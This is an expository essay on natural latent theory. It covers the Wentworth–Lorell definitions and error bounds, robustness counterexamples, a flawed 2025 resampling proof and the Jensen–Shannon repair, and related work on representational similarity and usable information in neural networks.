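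Under the deterministic version, the exact bias fails completely, because no number of flips can determine all of its infinitely many decimal places. It has to be rounded, and the definition doesn't specify how coarsely. The crudest rounding records only whether the coin favours heads or tails. Carol can estimate this from the median flip, which is the majority result in a batch. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. They use the median to illustrate a theorem and don't propose it as a natural latent. If it were used as one, its redundancy errors would be very small, but its mediation error would be about 2.9 bits, since it carries at most one of the 3.9 bits the batches share. Finer rounding would reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy errors.

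Errors measured in bits also need careful interpretation. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains in a footnote that "approximately determined" means low conditional entropy, which may or may not imply that some function of X gives the right value of the latent with high probability. Low conditional entropy does imply this, by a standard inequality. If H(Λ|X) is 0.1 bits, the best guess at Λ is wrong at most 5% of the time. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee low conditional entropy. If a decoder guesses Λ correctly 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% Λ could equally well be any of 2^1000 values, then H(Λ|X) is about ten bits, far above a one-bit threshold.

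A tester could avoid some of these problems by comparing each error with the trivial score for the same pair. For example, a latent might count only if its largest error is below a tenth of min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. This would rule out copies and constants, and the green lines would still pass. But the theory gives no reason to prefer a tenth to a half or a hundredth. The coin's bias, with an error of half a bit against a trivial score of 3.9 bits, would fail at a tenth and pass at a fifth.

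### Which variables?

All of these numbers also depend on how one describes the system. Suppose two quantities are jointly normal, with the same variance and a correlation of 0.9. They share −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) = 1.2 bits of information. One can also describe the system by their sum and difference without losing anything, because the original quantities can be worked out from these. But the sum and difference are uncorrelated, which makes them independent because they are jointly normal, so they share no information.

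The natural latent changes with the description. For the original pair, a common factor that accounts for the correlation has a mediation error of zero and stochastic redundancy errors of 0.46 bits each, while a constant has a mediation error of 1.2 bits and no redundancy error. The sum and the difference are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for them.

Jenner and colleagues made the same criticism using their example of two particles. Physicists sometimes describe such a pair by the particles' positions and sometimes by their centre of mass and separation, and the critics saw no way to tell which description is right. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the question by assuming that Alice and Bob can agree on a way to split what they observe into X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X and Y as separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require this.

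Wentworth replied to the critics that physics determines how to split the world into variables. Influences travel locally, and this gives "a very strong preferred way to 'slice it up'". He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and that an evolving creature's senses wouldn't deliver such mixtures either. You can still choose how to describe each patch, but that choice is harmless because, for example, a patch's temperature carries the same information about every other patch in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. A physicist who works on branches of the quantum wavefunction added that his field has the same problem. Several researchers there also use spatial locality to determine the preferred variables, which allows any redescription within a region but no mixing between regions.

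Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although this description mixes all of them. Wentworth's idea of a reasonable description therefore seemed narrower than what physicists might want. Jenner also doubted that local descriptions could be clearly distinguished from non-local ones. If you mix a few neighbouring variables, then mix the results with their neighbours, and so on, the final description mixes variables from all over the system, although every step was local.

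I find Wentworth's answer fairly convincing for a gas or a chair, because a person can at least point to regions of space and say which ones are far apart. It helps much less inside a network, because the units in a fully connected layer have no positions. Shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Between two purely linear steps, you can also rotate the activations and adjust the next weights to undo the rotation. Suppose the two correlated quantities above are such activations. They share 1.2 bits in their original form, 0.82 bits after a rotation of 22.5 degrees, and none after 45 degrees, yet the network's output is the same in all three cases.

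Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, a rotation would change the output. That is a reason to treat individual units as the variables, although a concept may not correspond to a single unit. Activations in image networks often roughly preserve the layout of the picture, language models have activations for each position in the text, and layers come in a fixed order. A tester could therefore choose activations from two distant places in an image, or from two different layers, and apply something like Wentworth's argument. But within a single layer at a single position, locality gives no reason to prefer one set of axes, and a tester who tries several can get different amounts of shared information from the same network.

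Even in physical space, someone has to decide which objects to compare. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's introductory post noted that any collection of dogs has a great many subsets. The latent for the subset of grey dogs with three legs includes being grey and having three legs as well as being a dog. The number of subsets doubles with each additional dog, so no mind could learn a latent for each subset, and the reader asked which latents an AI system would learn.

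Another reader pointed out that if all the trees near you are firs, your latent contains everything firs have in common, and it won't fit an acacia. On this reader's account, the set of all trees has no natural latent. Whatever you can recover from each individual tree leaves out what firs share only with other firs, so it can't make the trees independent of one another. The reader suggested treating each species as a variable and looking for "tree" one level up. The concept may well work that way, but a tester would then have to know which trees belong to which species before looking for it.

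### How many parts must share the information?

With more than two variables, a tester also has to decide how many of them should be enough to recover the latent. Jenner and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters with a system that contains every variable twice. Suppose the system consists of fifty fair coin flips and a second record of each. If any 99 of the 100 variables must be enough, the complete list of results is an exact natural latent, although it doesn't compress the flips at all. You can recover it without any one record by consulting the duplicate, and once you know all the results, learning one variable gives you no more information about another. If any single variable must be enough, the only latent you can recover exactly is a constant, because no fact about the flips appears in all 100 variables. A constant leaves fifty bits of dependence between the variables unexplained.

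A biased coin is a less extreme example. Its bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and the table shows how many bits of information about the bias you lose if you see only some of 1,000 flips.

| Number of flips that should be enough | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|
| 999 | 0.0007 bits |
| 500 | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 1.7 bits |
| 1 | 4.1 bits |

The coin, the flips and the latent are the same in every row, but the bias is an almost perfect natural latent in some rows and a very poor one in others.

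Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observations, for example into the first 500 rolls of a die and the last 500. Each group then counts as one variable and gives a fairly good estimate of the die's bias. They expect much better guarantees from this than from treating every roll separately, because their proven error bound grows with the number of variables. In their introductory post, they suggest comparing random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs to learn the general properties of dogs, because a single dog may be atypical, for example if it has lost a leg. How large the sets need to be depends on the quantity. As one reader observed, average wealth isn't a natural latent at realistic sample sizes, because a few enormous fortunes can dominate the average in one sample and be missing from the next.

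Somebody has to choose the groups, and for some concepts it is hard to see what they should be. Another reader asked how the theory handles a dog at the level of atoms. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, and you can't tell from a small clump of atoms either, unless it happens to be a piece of DNA. The reader's harder case was a precisely engineered nanomachine. One arm may be in the same position whether the machine is travelling or collecting material, so you may not be able to tell from any small part what the whole machine is doing.

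One of the two researchers replied that this was "an active topic for us right now". The researcher conceded that requiring every single part to be enough on its own is too strict for most everyday concepts. But requiring only that all the parts but one be enough is too weak, since you can take away far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. A condition in between might be that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough.

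The obvious formalization of this fails because a group of variables can contain information that no single variable in it contains. For example, given two coin flips and a third variable that records whether they matched, any two determine the remaining one, but no single variable gives any information about either of the others. Larger versions of this construction allow a message to be recovered from any 2% of the variables, while no single variable gives any information about it. Such systems need variables with an enormous number of possible values, so the researcher hoped that limiting this number would make the condition work. Even with that limit, someone would still have to choose the percentage of variables that must be enough to recover the information.

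## Do the guarantees survive small errors?

Suppose a tester has settled all these choices and found a natural latent, to within a small error, in one network. To predict anything about a second network, she needs a theorem that tolerates errors, because trained networks only approximate the distribution of their data, and two networks with different starting weights approximate it differently. If a tiny error in the theorem's premises allows a huge error in its conclusion, she can't use it to predict anything about real networks.

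### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

The theory's main guarantee, from the September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, concerns Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed variables, here X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever else Bob's latent contains. In the approximate version, let ε_med be Bob's mediation error and ε_red the larger of Alice's two deterministic redundancy errors. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most

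ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in the language of information theory and proves the same bound with a short argument.

1. Suppose you know Bob's latent and then see X1. At most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain, because X1 alone nearly determines it.
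2. Before you saw X1, your uncertainty was larger by whatever X1 told you about Alice's latent.
3. X2 also nearly determines Alice's latent. So what X1 told you is either information it shares with X2, which is at most ε_med bits once you know Bob's latent, or part of the ε_red bits that X2 leaves open.

If Alice's redundancy errors are each 0.1 bits and Bob's mediation error is 0.2 bits, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.4 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and the best guess at Alice's latent is wrong at most 20% of the time. For Carol's coin, the median's redundancy error of 0.058 bits implies that the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough.

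A tester could use numbers like these, but the theorem's assumptions are strict. Alice and Bob must divide their observations into X1 and X2 the same way, and Bob's latent must explain nearly all the dependence between X1 and X2. They must also agree exactly on the probabilities of X1 and X2. The bound has error terms for mediation and redundancy but none for disagreement about these probabilities, and two separately trained networks always disagree a little. The obvious fix is to add a term for the KL divergence between the two agents' distributions.

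### A million-bit disagreement

In June 2024, more than a year before the paper, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had ruled out this remedy. In its counterexample, X1 is a random million-bit message sent through a channel, and X2 is the output. X2 equals X1 if the channel works and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to the channel working.

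Alice's natural latent is the message. It mediates exactly between X1 and X2, and X1 determines it exactly. X2 fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, which adds an error of about a million times 2^−50, or 2^−30 bits (about a billionth of a bit). Bob's natural latent can be a constant because he expects almost no dependence between X1 and X2. His mediation error is also about 2^−30 bits. The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the message and Bob's contains none.

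Longer messages make the mismatch worse. With a message of n bits and a weight of 1/n² on the less likely hypothesis, the errors are about 1/n bits and the divergence is about 2 log₂ n bits, while the latents differ by n bits. A bound that depends only on the errors and the divergence must therefore grow exponentially with the divergence to cover every case.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* acknowledges that the two distributions, which diverge by 50 bits, are intuitively very different, and a reader argued that slightly different training sets are unlikely to differ in this way. This is a fair objection, but small differences can add up to 50 bits. Two language models that differ by only 0.05 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) are 50 bits apart over a thousand-token text.

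Much smaller divergences can also cause problems if you measure them in only one direction, as training usually does. Suppose the channel is always broken, but a network trained on it still assigns a 0.1% probability to the channel working. This error adds only 0.0014 bits per observation to the network's loss, compared with a perfect predictor. Yet the network's natural latent has to record the message whenever the output matches the input. Under the network's distribution, the latent carries 1,000 bits on average, with redundancy errors of only about 0.01 bits, while the natural latent of the true distribution carries no information. The KL divergence in the other direction is about 1,000 bits, but the standard training objective doesn't penalise it.

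Another reader doubted that latents should be robust to small updates, because systems that go through phase changes ought to need new concepts. A third suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for a working and a broken channel, with a probability for each. People handle competing hypotheses roughly this way, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't allow for it.

The post considered three possible fixes, which were replacing KL divergence with a different measure of closeness, requiring a latent to survive updates, and building a latent by redrawing each variable given the others. The redrawn latent does somewhat better in the channel example. Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. An update a month later added a general bound for latents of this kind, but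 the bound grows with the number of variables, and the post called it "kinda mediocre". A follow-up, *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, contains a related theorem about weighted averages of models. If a latent stays natural however you change the weights, it is natural for each model separately. Its example is an average of stock-price models, one of which returns random numbers. Shifting weight to that model would expose the flaw.

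The third way out was to define latents over a single "true" distribution instead of each agent's own. An experimenter can do something like this by showing two networks the same images and treating their activations as latents for those images. It then no longer matters if the networks disagree about how likely an image is, because the images come from the dataset. But the bound is a theorem, so it must hold if its premises do. The experiment could only test whether the second network's activations account for the dependence between X1 and X2, which the theorem doesn't imply.

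### The resampling theorem of 2025

Small errors also caused trouble within a single distribution. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for a proof of Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about replacing stochastic latents with deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell gave their own proof in August, but it relied on an invalid theorem, which appeared separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

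In the bent-coin example, someone flips a coin 100 times and attaches a label that identifies it. You replace the label with one chosen at random, using the probability of each coin given flips 51 to 100. The new label depends only on those flips, so one of the two stochastic redundancy conditions holds exactly. By the theorem, the other still holds approximately, with an error of at most 9ε if both errors were at most ε for the old label.

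Replacing the latent with a constant most of the time scales all the errors down by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. When two distributions are close, KL divergence is approximately twice the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, which is an ordinary squared distance. The proof then went from the first distribution to the last in three steps, each no longer than √ε. The total distance was therefore at most 3√ε, and squaring it gave the bound of 9ε.

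Harwood and Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves and worked through the published proof for practice. After about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they found that the shrinking step didn't work. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to one, but shrinking makes their difference small and leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, if P gives an outcome a probability of one in 1,000 and Q gives it one in 100,000, the KL divergence is more than twice the approximation. It remains so if you make both probabilities a thousand times smaller.

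The two critics posted about the flaw in October, with an example in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the old ones. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical checks and blamed rounding errors. One of the critics had also blamed rounding errors, and spent a full day looking for a bug before redoing the calculation with more precise arithmetic. The critics soon found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so the theorem fails however large the constant is.

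In these examples, nearly all the probability is on one outcome, and some others have probabilities as low as 10^−91. No dataset would contain such outcomes. They may never matter in practice, but a tester relying on the theorem couldn't rule them out by collecting more data.

Wentworth and Lorell put the chance above 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The translation guarantee in their September paper has a separate proof, so it still held. But they had switched the paper from stochastic to deterministic latents because they believed the August result meant the change would lose no generality. Without that result, the guarantee might have covered far fewer cases.

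### Which measure of error?

Within days Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result. If the latent is redrawn from X1 and then again from X2, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the divergences that each redrawing would cause alone. This result averages over outcomes using their original probabilities, whereas the August theorem needed an average using the resampled ones. The difference matters because, as a reader pointed out, an outcome that was almost impossible at first barely affects the original errors but can dominate the new error if redrawing makes it much more common.

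On 31 October, David Lorell published a repair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds one bit. Its square root is a true distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and one can add up steps as the August proof had tried to do. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε1 and ε2 and mediation error ε_med, and you redraw it from X1, one redundancy error becomes zero. Each of the other two errors is at most

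5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med).

Lorell also proved tighter bounds, such as (2√ε1 + √ε2)² for the remaining redundancy error. If the three original errors are 0.01 bits each, the tighter bound is 0.09 bits and the simple one is 0.15. Since no Jensen-Shannon error can exceed one bit, even the tighter bound rules out no possible value once the original errors each reach a ninth of a bit.

Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth "aren't sure" whether to switch everything over from KL divergence, which they had used in nearly all their earlier work. He thought the Jensen-Shannon divergence looked "somewhat ad-hoc" by comparison, and wanted a more solid justification for whichever measure they chose. One commenter argued that KL divergence is the right tool only for measuring the loss from using a false distribution in place of a true one. Another thought that a mind with a bad model of the world incurs exactly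 this loss, so KL divergence suited the theory well.

In the broken-channel example, Alice and Bob are almost exactly one bit apart by the Jensen-Shannon measure, the largest value possible, so there is no reason to expect their latents to match. But under the expectations of the network that gives a working channel a probability of 0.1%, a constant latent has a mediation error of about 1,000 bits by KL divergence and 0.0005 bits by Jensen-Shannon. Both the constant and the latent that records the message pass a Jensen-Shannon threshold of 0.002 bits, so by that standard both are very nearly natural for the same distribution, although the message latent carries 1,000 bits on average and the constant carries none. A bounded measure gives little weight to rare events, however much information they involve, so the translation guarantee, which counts bits, can't simply be carried over to it.

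### The conjecture in 2026

Harwood and Gillen couldn't repair the original proof, but they still believed its conclusion. Further numerical searches refined their rough estimate that the best deterministic latent has at most twice the total error of the best stochastic one. The worst ratio was about 1.82 for two binary variables and about 1.79 for variables with three values each, apart from a few cases in which the optimiser got stuck. They also pointed out that the conjecture holds when the errors are zero and seems to hold under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

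On 11 August 2026, *Redux* announced a new proof of the conjecture. The result compares the sum of the two latents' errors, and a commenter showed that a natural stronger version is false. The counterexample is a stochastic latent that copies X with probability one in a million and is otherwise constant. Its mediation error is very slightly lower than a constant's. If the deterministic latent had to mediate at least as well, it couldn't be constant, and for some variables its redundancy errors would have to be enormously larger than the stochastic latent's. Allowing any fixed increase in the mediation error, however small, makes the ratio of the redundancy errors finite.

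The 2025 proof had been public for about eight weeks when Harwood and Gillen reported the flaw, and the new one has been public for about as long. If the new proof is correct, a tester can look for stochastic latents, which are easier to detect, and know that comparable deterministic ones exist. But the conjecture concerns one distribution at a time. It doesn't help with two networks whose predictions differ slightly, so the 2024 counterexample still applies.

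### Networks with nearly the same outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, a group outside this line of research, found a similar problem in a standard family of networks (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, NeurIPS 2025). These models turn each input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and each possible output y into a vector g(y). The probability of y given x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The family includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2.

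Earlier work showed that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this does not always hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, some pair of models is at least that close but has embeddings that are far from linear transformations of each other.

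In the construction, each label is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the embeddings of the images with that label cluster around it. The second model has the same arrows in a different order, and each cluster has moved with its label. Each image's embedding is still closest in direction to the right label's arrow, but the labels have different neighbours. Lengthening all the arrows makes both models almost certain of the right label. The models still differ in which wrong label is the second most likely, but the probabilities of the wrong labels are so small that this difference adds very little to the KL divergence.

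Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. The mean canonical correlation in the table would be 1 if the embeddings were linear transformations of each other.

| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They saw a similar reshuffling in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that almost equally good networks can organise their concepts differently. It is weaker evidence about close distributions, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, higher than in any row of the table.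 The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which forces the ten classes into a ring and makes their order matter more than it would in an ordinary classifier.

To restore the guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues then proposed a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so disagreements about unlikely labels count as well. If two models are within ε by this measure, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair, with two dimensions, were about 1.55 apart.

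In a further experiment, they trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with twenty random starts for each width from 16 to 256 units per layer. They kept the networks that reached 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to one another under the new distance measure and had more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to guarantee any similarity.

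## Does the theory say what to look for inside a network?

Nielsen and colleagues could compare networks because they had decided in advance to count two representations as the same if one set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other. The theorems about natural latents don't require a linear relationship. They limit how many bits of uncertainty one latent leaves about another, and that number doesn't depend on how a network encodes the latents.

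### Information without an encoding

Jenner and colleagues illustrated the problem with a one-way permutation, a rule f that gives every possible input a different output and is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A small version takes the remainder when 3^x is divided by 17. As x runs from 1 to 16, the remainders start 3, 9, 10, 13, 5 and include each number from 1 to 16 exactly once, so a short table is enough to find x from the remainder. With a well-chosen 600-digit prime in place of 17, a computer can still find the remainder in a moment, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover x within the lifetime of the universe. Yet a random input X and its output f(X) share H(X) bits of information, the maximum possible, because each determines the other.

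Suppose Alice's latent is Λ and Bob's is f(Λ), where f relabels the values of Λ. Relabelling doesn't change any entropy, so every error in the definition of a natural latent is the same for both. Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about Alice's, by the translation guarantee, but nobody could use it in practice to find out what Alice knows. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that "learning the same abstractions" is supposed to mean that translation is fairly easy, and that the hopes for alignment depend on this. They doubted that information theory alone could express such a claim. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of the universality hypothesis also covers circuits, the computations inside a network.

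The concepts in a trained network aren't deliberately encrypted, but finding them involves milder forms of the same difficulty. Suppose a tester wants to find where an image classifier represents "tree". The network computes each layer from the one before, so no layer can carry more information about trees than the pixels do. Judged by mutual information, the pixels are therefore at least as good a place to look as any layer. An untrained network with random weights and wide enough layers will usually give every picture in a dataset different activations, so its layers also keep all the information the pictures contain about trees. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned the concept from one that hasn't. The theorems also don't help the tester choose a layer, or decide whether to look at single units, directions (weighted sums of activations) or more complicated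 functions.

Before the 2023 critique, a reader pointed out to Wentworth that the only guaranteed way to get the information back out of an image model is to run it as usual, which doesn't provide an overview of what the model has learned. Wentworth thought the exponential-family arguments suggested that the information would be in a fairly convenient format, but he didn't yet know how to match the variables in those arguments to anything in a network. He later came to doubt the arguments. When Jenner and colleagues listed encoding among the gaps in the theory, he replied that he totally agreed and had been working mainly on it for the past month.

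Researchers can also study the encoding by starting with the network. Jenner and colleagues argued that tracing how a network transforms its inputs lets researchers test guesses about what its activations mean. Wentworth answered that this had worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors, and fails in the later layers of image networks. Jenner agreed. The question of encoding was still open at the end of 2025. In that year's update of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents reveal a lot about which information the parts of a system must pass around, but "a lot less about how to represent it".

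### Counting only what a reader can use

Jenner and colleagues mentioned that a version of information theory with computational limits already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by choosing a set V of allowed readers. Each reader f sees an observation x and gives odds for an unknown y, and can also give odds without seeing x. The measure compares the best that these readers can do in the two situations:

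I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any function f in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average achievable without x. Functions in V may ignore x, so the difference, I_V = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

Under this restriction, processing a message can increase the usable information in it, which is impossible with mutual information. For example, an encrypted message gives a reader of ordinary text almost no usable information about the sender's plans until someone decrypts it. Usable information also has a direction, because a reader may be able to work out f(X) from X but not X from f(X).

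A layer with two units shows how this could help a tester. Suppose each activation is +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether the two signs agree. Together the activations carry one bit about the concept. A linear reader, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into odds, recovers none of it. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, the same reader recovers the whole bit. The tester can then say that the concept becomes linearly readable between these two layers, which mutual information could never show. The invented experiment with the fifty discs used a measure of this kind when it counted the bits that a linear decoder recovers.

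Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. One popular estimator of mutual information can't give a value above the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so with 1,024 examples its limit is ten bits, even for a million-bit message. Xu and colleagues proved error bounds for usable information with limited readers. In their linear case, if inputs and targets have length at most one, a million examples give an estimate within about 0.05 bits of the true value with 90% confidence. With ten thousand examples the error bound is 0.45 bits, which is of little use because usable information in this case can't exceed 0.72 bits. The bound doesn't depend on the number of activations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the reader would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

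The tester still has to pick the readers. A large neural network used as a reader might compute "tree" from the pixels by itself, while a linear reader misses anything that isn't stored linearly. The network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums, which is a sensible reason to choose a linear reader. But that reason comes from how networks are built, not from natural abstraction theory.

Adopting such a measure would also mean proving the theorems again. It would help with the scrambled latent. Suppose X1 and X2 are both plain copies of a message, and Bob's latent is the scrambled version. A reader who can't unscramble it still learns about X2 from X1, so under the new measure Bob's latent doesn't account for the dependence between them. But the translation guarantee can fail for other readers. Suppose X1 is one pair of fair coins and X2 is another. The coins either match in both pairs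 or differ in both, and everything else is random. Alice's latent records whether they match, which anyone can see from either pair. Some readers can do any calculation but must give separate odds for each coin, as some image models do for each pixel. After seeing the first pair, such a reader still gives 50% for each coin in the second. By this measure the pairs share no information, so Bob can use a constant as his latent. All the errors in the guarantee are then zero, yet Bob's latent leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Alice's. Under mutual information the pairs share one bit, so a constant wouldn't account for their dependence.

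In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also use limited readers, but to measure how much learnable structure a dataset contains. Their work is relevant to the gas because an exact, reversible simulation loses no mutual information, so only an observer with limited precision or computing power has a reason to fall back on the energy. Finzi and colleagues treat chaotic systems this way, separating the detail that such an observer can't predict from the statistical regularities it can learn. They call the learnable part epiplexity and define it as the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget.

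Researchers can estimate a real network's epiplexity as roughly the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If a language model's loss averages 0.1 bits per token above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits. But this is a single number for everything the network has learned, and two networks with the same number could have learned different concepts and stored them in different places.

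### Starting from physics or from minds

Wentworth's 2025 update describes two ways forward. The "territory-first" route is to look for properties of physical systems that make one summary better than all others. For example, chaos makes energy the best summary of a gas. The "mind-first" route is to look for general laws about how training stores patterns in a network.

Most of the theory so far belongs to the territory-first route. Wentworth thinks natural latents, besides identifying information that travels, can partly determine how to divide it up, for example into the separate wires and transistors of a circuit. But he lists many open problems. Natural latents might identify the variables in the gas laws, but they don't give the relations between those variables. He also has no efficient way to generate a realistic detailed state from a summary.

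Another open question is why engineers draw nearly everything as boxes joined by lines. If natural abstractions always had this form, a tester would know roughly what shape to look for in a network. One commenter suspected that the form reflects human limits. A molecular simulation can reproduce the fact that methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, but a diagram of the causes would need too many arrows for a person to follow, so nobody draws one. A network that can keep track of more arrows than a person might not organize its computation into boxes at all.

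On the mind-first route, Wentworth hopes to discover how networks represent the structure of their environment before anyone knows what that structure is. Researchers could then read natural abstractions out of a network that had learned them. He considers this route much less developed. His tools for it include singular learning theory, which relates learning to how loosely the data constrain a network's parameters, and commutative diagrams, in which two paths from the same starting point give the same result. For a gear, one path is to simulate every atom for a second and then calculate the gear's angle. The other is to calculate the new angle directly from the gear's present angle and speed.

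Wentworth writes that such diagrams have surprising approximate solutions in neural networks, "like e.g. sparse activations", where only a few units are active for any one input. He doesn't specify how few, in which layers, or how closely the two paths must agree. A constant summary would make any diagram commute, just as a constant latent satisfies the redundancy conditions. Sparse activations also have other explanations, such as the common practice of replacing negative values with zero, which can leave about half of a network's units inactive even when its weights are random.

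The most concrete proposal is *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*. It considers two electronic components in series, trained together to pass on a 0 or a 1. At the input, voltages up to 1.2 count as 0 and voltages from 3.5 to 5 count as 1. The components can use any code they like between them. For instance, they might represent 0 by a voltage below 0.5 or above 4.6, and 1 by something in the middle. Once the codes at each interface are fixed, the parameters of each component can vary independently of the other's. The number of working combinations is therefore one component's count times the other's, and its logarithm is a sum:

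H(Θ|API) = H(Θ1|API1, API2) + H(Θ2|API2, API3).

Θ1 and Θ2 are the components' parameters, and each API is the code at one interface. The proposal predicts that training will arrive at codes that bring this sum close to its maximum. Suppose an ordinary code in the middle works with 200 settings of the first component and 300 of the second, while the odd code works with 20 and 50. The ordinary code then has 60,000 combinations and the odd one has 1,000, so training should favour the ordinary code.

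Nobody can count the settings of a network with a billion parameters, and the proposal doesn't explain how to find the interfaces in one. If each component had only twenty on-off switches, a researcher could count every setting, train many copies and compare the results. The claim about the maximum is an educated guess. Even in a small network, much of the count is uninformative. One commenter noted that you can reorder 500 hidden units in 500! ways (about 10^1134) without changing the output, whatever the network has learned. Another commenter objected that real tasks use up nearly all of a network's spare capacity, so few settings fit all the data. He suggested counting separately for each input, because the part that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely when the input is unrelated to the tower.

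In his update, Wentworth describes the proposal as undeveloped and probably the wrong approach, but useful for showing the kind of result he wants. The proposal contains no mediation or redundancy condition, so a correct prediction would be evidence about training, but natural latents might still be the wrong description of concepts.

### What can a network learn?

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research group on the learning theory of AI alignment, thinks the theory needs to deal with the learning process, and that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, researchers should ask which abstractions a mind can learn at all, from how many examples, and with how much computation. She conjectures that, under suitable conditions, agents with similar information come to agree about the world, but that agreement alone wouldn't give their beliefs the same internal structure. She expects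 that agents need some compact language to learn efficiently, and considers Wentworth's graphical models a candidate, though probably not quite the right one.

Wentworth had already answered a similar objection. When a reader asked him to prove that the models his theory describes are efficiently learnable, he replied that this was the wrong question. Many different systems won't necessarily arrive at a concept just because it is easy to learn, and minds might all converge on an easy part of a class of models even if the whole class is too hard to learn. He wanted to know whether abstractions of his kind are useful to a wide variety of minds, and he expected to find out by looking inside networks. The reader then asked how to state this rigorously for a particular learning algorithm.

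Being learnable is necessary, though Wentworth is right that it isn't enough. Suppose two rows of 100 coin flips are random except that, across the same fifty hidden positions, the number of heads is either even in both rows or odd in both. Whether that number is even or odd is an exact natural latent, because either row determines it and it accounts for all the dependence between the rows. Solving simultaneous equations can identify the hidden positions from a little over a hundred pairs of rows. But networks improve by small steps, and a guess that gets most of the positions right predicts no better than one that gets none.

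A commenter on the 2025 update made this point about singular learning theory, which in its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible parameter setting. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses information from only a small neighbourhood of settings at a time. He estimated, without working it out rigorously or testing it, that a solution whose 1,000 parts are useless until all are in place takes about e^(1000c) steps to find, where c depends on the algorithm. If the solution can be split into useful pieces of at most 50 parts each, the time is closer to e^(50c). With c at 0.1, the first solution takes about 10^43 steps and the second about 150. His example of a task that can't be split up is the same kind of even-or-odd problem.

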